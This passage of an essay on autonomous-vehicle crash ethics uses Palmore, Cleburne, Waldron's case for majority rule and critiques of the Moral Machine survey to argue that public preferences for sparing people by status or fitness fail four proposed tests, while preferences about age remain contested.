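In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. The justices accepted that the girl might face pressures she would not face with two white parents. They still held that, although private biases may be beyond the law's reach, "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

The following year, in *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with prejudice that came from voters. The owner of a house in Texas wanted to lease it as a home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The city classed the home as a hospital for the "feeble-minded", which needed a special permit, and the council refused the permit by three votes to one. Most owners of property within 200 feet opposed the home, and elderly neighbours feared it.

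The council also had other reasons, which the justices checked against the buildings that the city allowed on the same site without a permit. The council feared a flood, but a flood would be just as dangerous for a nursing home. It thought 13 residents too many, but it would have let 13 students live there as a fraternity. It worried that pupils at the school across the street might harass the residents, although about 30 of those pupils had intellectual disabilities themselves. The justices rejected these reasons, which left only the neighbours' feelings, and "mere negative attitudes, or fear" were not enough to justify the refusal. They added that the city's voters could not have ordered the refusal by referendum either.

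The court reached this result without treating intellectual disability like race. It applied the lenient test that most laws pass, partly because legislators had recently done much to help disabled people, but the city still lost. A preference about status or weight could fail the same test even if judges never gave homeless or large people special protection. The constitutional rule binds governments, so it would apply more clearly to a regulator that approved biased software than to a company that wrote it.

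*Palmore* also bears on the warning about sales. Suppose a regulator has nothing against homeless people but lets cars favour executives because buyers would otherwise stay away. The regulator would be reasoning as the Florida judge did, acting on other people's bias to avoid the harm that bias might do.

The harm could be much greater than in *Palmore*, though. In the earlier example, neutral software cut the homeless man's yearly risk from 10 in a million to 4, and software that favours executives cut it to 5. If only a third of drivers accepted the neutral cars, his risk would fall only to about 8, so he would have a reason to prefer the biased rule if everybody bought the biased cars. A regulator who refused that rule on principle would protect his equal standing but leave him less safe. This would happen only if many buyers would rather give up a safer car than let it treat a homeless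 man equally, and no survey has found many such people. A regulator should see strong evidence of them before allowing the biased rule.

### Is an online survey a vote?

Waldron's argument for majority decisions holds only under four conditions. The society must have working democratic institutions, with a legislature that all adults elect. It must have independent courts that work well. Most people must be committed to the rights of individuals and minorities. And they must disagree in good faith about what those rights are. If one of these conditions fails, his argument no longer shows that judges shouldn't decide instead, though he doesn't conclude that they should.

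Many of the countries where people answered the Moral Machine roughly meet these conditions, but the survey differs from the votes Waldron defends. Visitors chose whether to take part and could play as often as they liked, so some had far more influence than others, and people without internet access had none. They answered by clicking on a picture, without the committees, public hearings and several rounds of debate that a bill usually goes through. In an interview, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Edmond Awad says the team kept the text to a minimum to reach more people and made some choices that were not ideal for a scientific experiment.

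The Moral Machine's question was also the wrong one for Waldron's argument, because he defends votes about what rights people have. Visitors had to choose which group a car should kill, and those who thought that the homeless man had a right to equal treatment had no way to say so. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did so when the groups differed in status. The forced choices therefore don't show that the public disagrees with the ban on ranking people by status.

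An average marginal component effect (AMCE) can favour executives even when six out of ten people would save the homeless man, so it can contradict the result of a majority vote. Waldron's case for majority rule rests on treating voters as equals, so it can't justify a method that lets four people outvote six.

The German ban comes much closer to what Waldron had in mind. The Ethics Commission was unelected, but the Bundestag debated and passed the statute in 2021. When a survey result contradicts the ban, the conflict is between an unrepresentative sample and an elected parliament, not between the people and a court, and on Waldron's argument the parliament should prevail. The EU's ban has weaker democratic credentials, because the European Commission adopted it under powers that the European Parliament and national ministers had given it.

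If the Bundestag repealed the ban and let cars favour executives, the Federal Constitutional Court might have to decide whether to overrule elected lawmakers. Waldron points out that giving judges the last word helps an unpopular group only if judges have more sympathy for it than voters do. It isn't obvious that judges would have more sympathy for homeless people, since most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore status. Homeless people may have more to fear from a law based on surveys that force respondents to choose whom to spare than from an informed public.

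### What surveys may be used for

The Moral Machine team has usually claimed less for its data than critics suggest. Its article for Behavioral Scientist describes the role of such surveys as "modest yet valuable", under responsible oversight. In the interview, Awad repeats the team's idea that the public could act as a tie-breaker, but only between defensible options. He says it is better to ignore the public when it gives the highest priority to people of high status. He thinks governments might also decline to favour children, but would have to present that decision in a way people could accept.

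This proposal is sensible, but before a survey can break a tie, someone has to do the hardest part, which is deciding which options are defensible. Awad has already ruled out favouring executives, and did so without asking the public. The proposal works best for choices that the law leaves open. For example, a car that keeps its lane and a car that chooses at random both obey Rule 9, and people in one small experiment accepted lane-keeping more readily. A government could follow that preference without violating anyone's rights.

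Screening preferences for bias, as Savulescu and colleagues propose, and then comparing them with ethical theories could help decide which options are defensible. The preference for executives would probably fail the screening, and few theories would support it if it passed. The preference for saving more lives does much better, although someone who refuses to add up lives would still object.

Age shows the limits of this method. Theories that favour saving years of life conflict with the view that every life has equal worth at every age, so following a preference only as far as the theories support it might lead to a weighted lottery, or to nothing at all. The screening can also be circular, because we can't call the preference for the young a bias until we know whether age is a good reason for saving someone, which is the question the method was meant to answer. Savulescu and colleagues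 never meant the method to be used without judgement, and their later article presents public preferences as one source for policy among others.

John Harris would exclude the survey from the discussion. According to Paulo and colleagues, he compares using it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. He describes the answers as "ill informed, unconsidered preferences" and says that real public morality develops slowly, through history, art, literature and experience. His view of equal worth, which *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) also discusses, leaves little for a survey to add because it depends on how much the homeless man wants to go on living, not on a stranger's opinion of his life.

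Harris also appeals to the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they did it to survive. More than a century later, English judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing the weaker twin would die, but only after a long and careful legal process. Harris concludes that nobody should settle such matters in advance with a computer game.

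Paulo and colleagues reply that both cases were about what particular people could do in an emergency, whereas somebody has to write a general rule for cars before any emergency happens. They add that democracies change their laws, often because public opinion has changed, so a preference isn't immoral just because it conflicts with today's law. Philosophers are not clearly better judges than anyone else. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even experts judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them.

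Harris is right that popularity doesn't make a view true, but Waldron can accept this. Even if there is a correct answer about whether a car should spare a child, reasonable people who can't agree on it need a fair way to decide, and comparing morality to the shape of the earth doesn't provide one. Harris's complaint about thoughtless answers is stronger, because it applies to this survey but wouldn't apply to a parliament that had spent a year on the subject.

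Human-rights law offers another reason to reject the survey. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life without discrimination, and Article 2 allows killing only in a few situations, such as defending someone from unlawful violence or putting down a riot. None of these situations covers a program that always kills one category of people, so on this argument a government could not allow it even if every voter approved.

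The ban on discrimination matters more here than the list of exceptions, because the list was written for force that the state uses against people, and in a dilemma someone dies whatever the car does. But the European Court of Human Rights permits differences in treatment that have an objective and reasonable justification. In *Schwizgebel v. Switzerland* (2010), it accepted that Swiss authorities could refuse a woman a second adoption because of her age. A state might try to justify sparing the young by the years of life saved, but sparing executives would be much harder to justify.

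A carmaker could not easily use the survey as a defence in court either. British judges decide whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person, traditionally described as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, would have done. The UK Supreme Court said in 2014 that nobody can prove this by calling actual passengers as witnesses, because the judges are applying a legal standard. The same reasoning would apply to the survey's forty million answers.

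### Four tests for a preference

These arguments suggest four questions that lawmakers can ask about a preference before they act on it.

Harris's complaint about unconsidered answers is the reason to check whether people still endorse a preference on reflection. A preference has little claim to be what the public wants if people give it up as soon as they are allowed to refuse to choose or are shown an estimate of their own bias.

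Under the Ethics Commission's condition of equal prior risk, each person must be able to accept a rule before knowing their place in a crash. This also guards against the danger Waldron describes, that a majority will vote to put the burden on the people it outvotes. People know roughly who they are when they decide whether to accept a rule, but not whether they will ever be in a crash.

The justices in *Cleburne* asked whether the home posed any danger that a fraternity house would not. Lawmakers can likewise ask whether a preference depends on how likely people are to be hurt, and how badly, or on what others think they are worth. Dworkin objected to the second kind of reason in external preferences.

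On Ely's argument, it matters whether a rule burdens a group that is already disadvantaged, because such a group has the least chance of getting a bad rule changed.

| Test | Status | Age | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed on reflection? | No, most people want cars to ignore it | Unclear, answers depend on the alternative | Probably not, but fewer studies asked |
| Acceptable to each person in advance? | No, homeless people know they would lose | Yes over a whole life, no for people already old | No, many large people know they would lose |
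| Risk or worth? | Mostly worth | Often the years at stake, sometimes worth | Often worth, and the risk may favour large people |
| Burdens a disadvantaged group? | Yes | In some ways, but old people have political power | Yes |

Sparing people by status fails all four tests, and sparing them by fitness fails three and probably the fourth. The tests give conflicting results for age. More evidence could not fully resolve that conflict, because part of it depends on whether we compare people over their whole lives or at the same moment.

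The condition that everyone could accept a rule is also easy to misuse. Suppose people had to choose a rule without knowing whether they were rich or poor. The executive could expect to live another 40 years and the homeless man another 25, a gap like the one between the richest and poorest Americans. With an even chance of being either man, they would live 16.25 more years on average with a coin toss and 20 if the rule spared the executive. They would choose to spare the executive, because the poor already die earlier. Choosing without knowing who they are can thus lead people to treat one disadvantage as a reason for another. For this reason, the test lets people know who they are, and lawmakers shouldn't use it without asking who is already worse off.

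A doctor on her way to patients raises a different conflict. The reason for sparing her is the risk to her patients, and many people would probably endorse it on reflection. But a general rule favouring useful people would fail the advance-acceptance and disadvantage tests, while the rule about giving way to ambulances passes both because anyone might need one.

The tests can also be more permissive than the law. A car that steered away from a pedestrian because the pedestrian was frail would pass the tests about risk and disadvantage, although Rule 9 forbids it. Lawmakers can defend the simpler ban by arguing that cars judge frailty badly and that courts can't easily check how a car made that judgment, but these reasons are practical and could weaken as sensors improve.

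When the tests conflict, they should not all count equally. A majority can't fairly judge a preference that rests on a judgment of people's worth and burdens a disadvantaged group, so that preference should lose even if it is popular and stable. Oregon's ranking shows why popularity is a poor defence, since respondents who wished nobody harm still led the state to count disabled people's survival for less. If a preference doesn't have both faults, as with age, the disagreement looks more like the ones Waldron describes, and an elected legislature can reasonably settle it. Lawmakers would then have been entitled to adopt the German and EU bans on using age, and could reconsider them.

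### Anti-discrimination principles have majorities behind them too

A defender of the surveys can object that this argument applies a double standard. The principle that everyone's life has equal worth also rests on intuitions, and nobody has proved it. Anti-discrimination laws exist because majorities in parliaments voted for them. The defender can then ask why intuition and majority support are enough to justify the principle but not the preference that cars should spare executives.

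Intuitions must carry some weight. Paulo and colleagues cite the political philosopher David Miller, who thinks that a theory of justice must be tested partly against everyday beliefs. But we can also test those beliefs against one another. The principle of equal worth explains why most people reject ranking lives by race or religion, and why a burglar has the same claim to an ambulance as anyone else, while the preference for executives doesn't explain any other moral judgment. When the Moral Machine's visitors saw their own answers on the status slider, they chose equality more often than any other position. Those who gave up the preference were relying on another intuition that they trusted more.

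The point about majorities rests on a confusion between the origin of a legal rule and the reason for it. In 1959 two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum refused to give women the vote in national elections. In 1971 about two thirds voted in favour. If the right had come from the majority, women would have had no valid complaint in 1959, but they plainly did, and many made it. The second referendum gave legal force to a claim that was already valid. Similarly, if the EU repealed its ban, homeless people would lose their legal protection but would still have their argument against cars that rank them last.

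Another common reply is that a majority can choose to limit its own power. People who know they may act badly under pressure adopt a bill of rights in advance, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Waldron rejects this comparison in most cases. He says Ulysses wanted protection from temporary madness, whereas citizens who come to understand a right differently have changed their minds, and he sees no reason why their earlier view should bind them.

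Waldron's distinction separates status from age. People give answers based on status in a few seconds and withdraw them when they get the chance, so these answers do look like something they would want protection from. A law against acting on them holds people to their own better judgement. By contrast, many people who would save a child still say so when they may refuse to choose, and some become more willing after imagining that they could be either person. If a country's parliament listened to pensioners and parents and then allowed cars to favour children, the country would be changing its mind, and an earlier ban would not be enough to show that the new decision was wrong.
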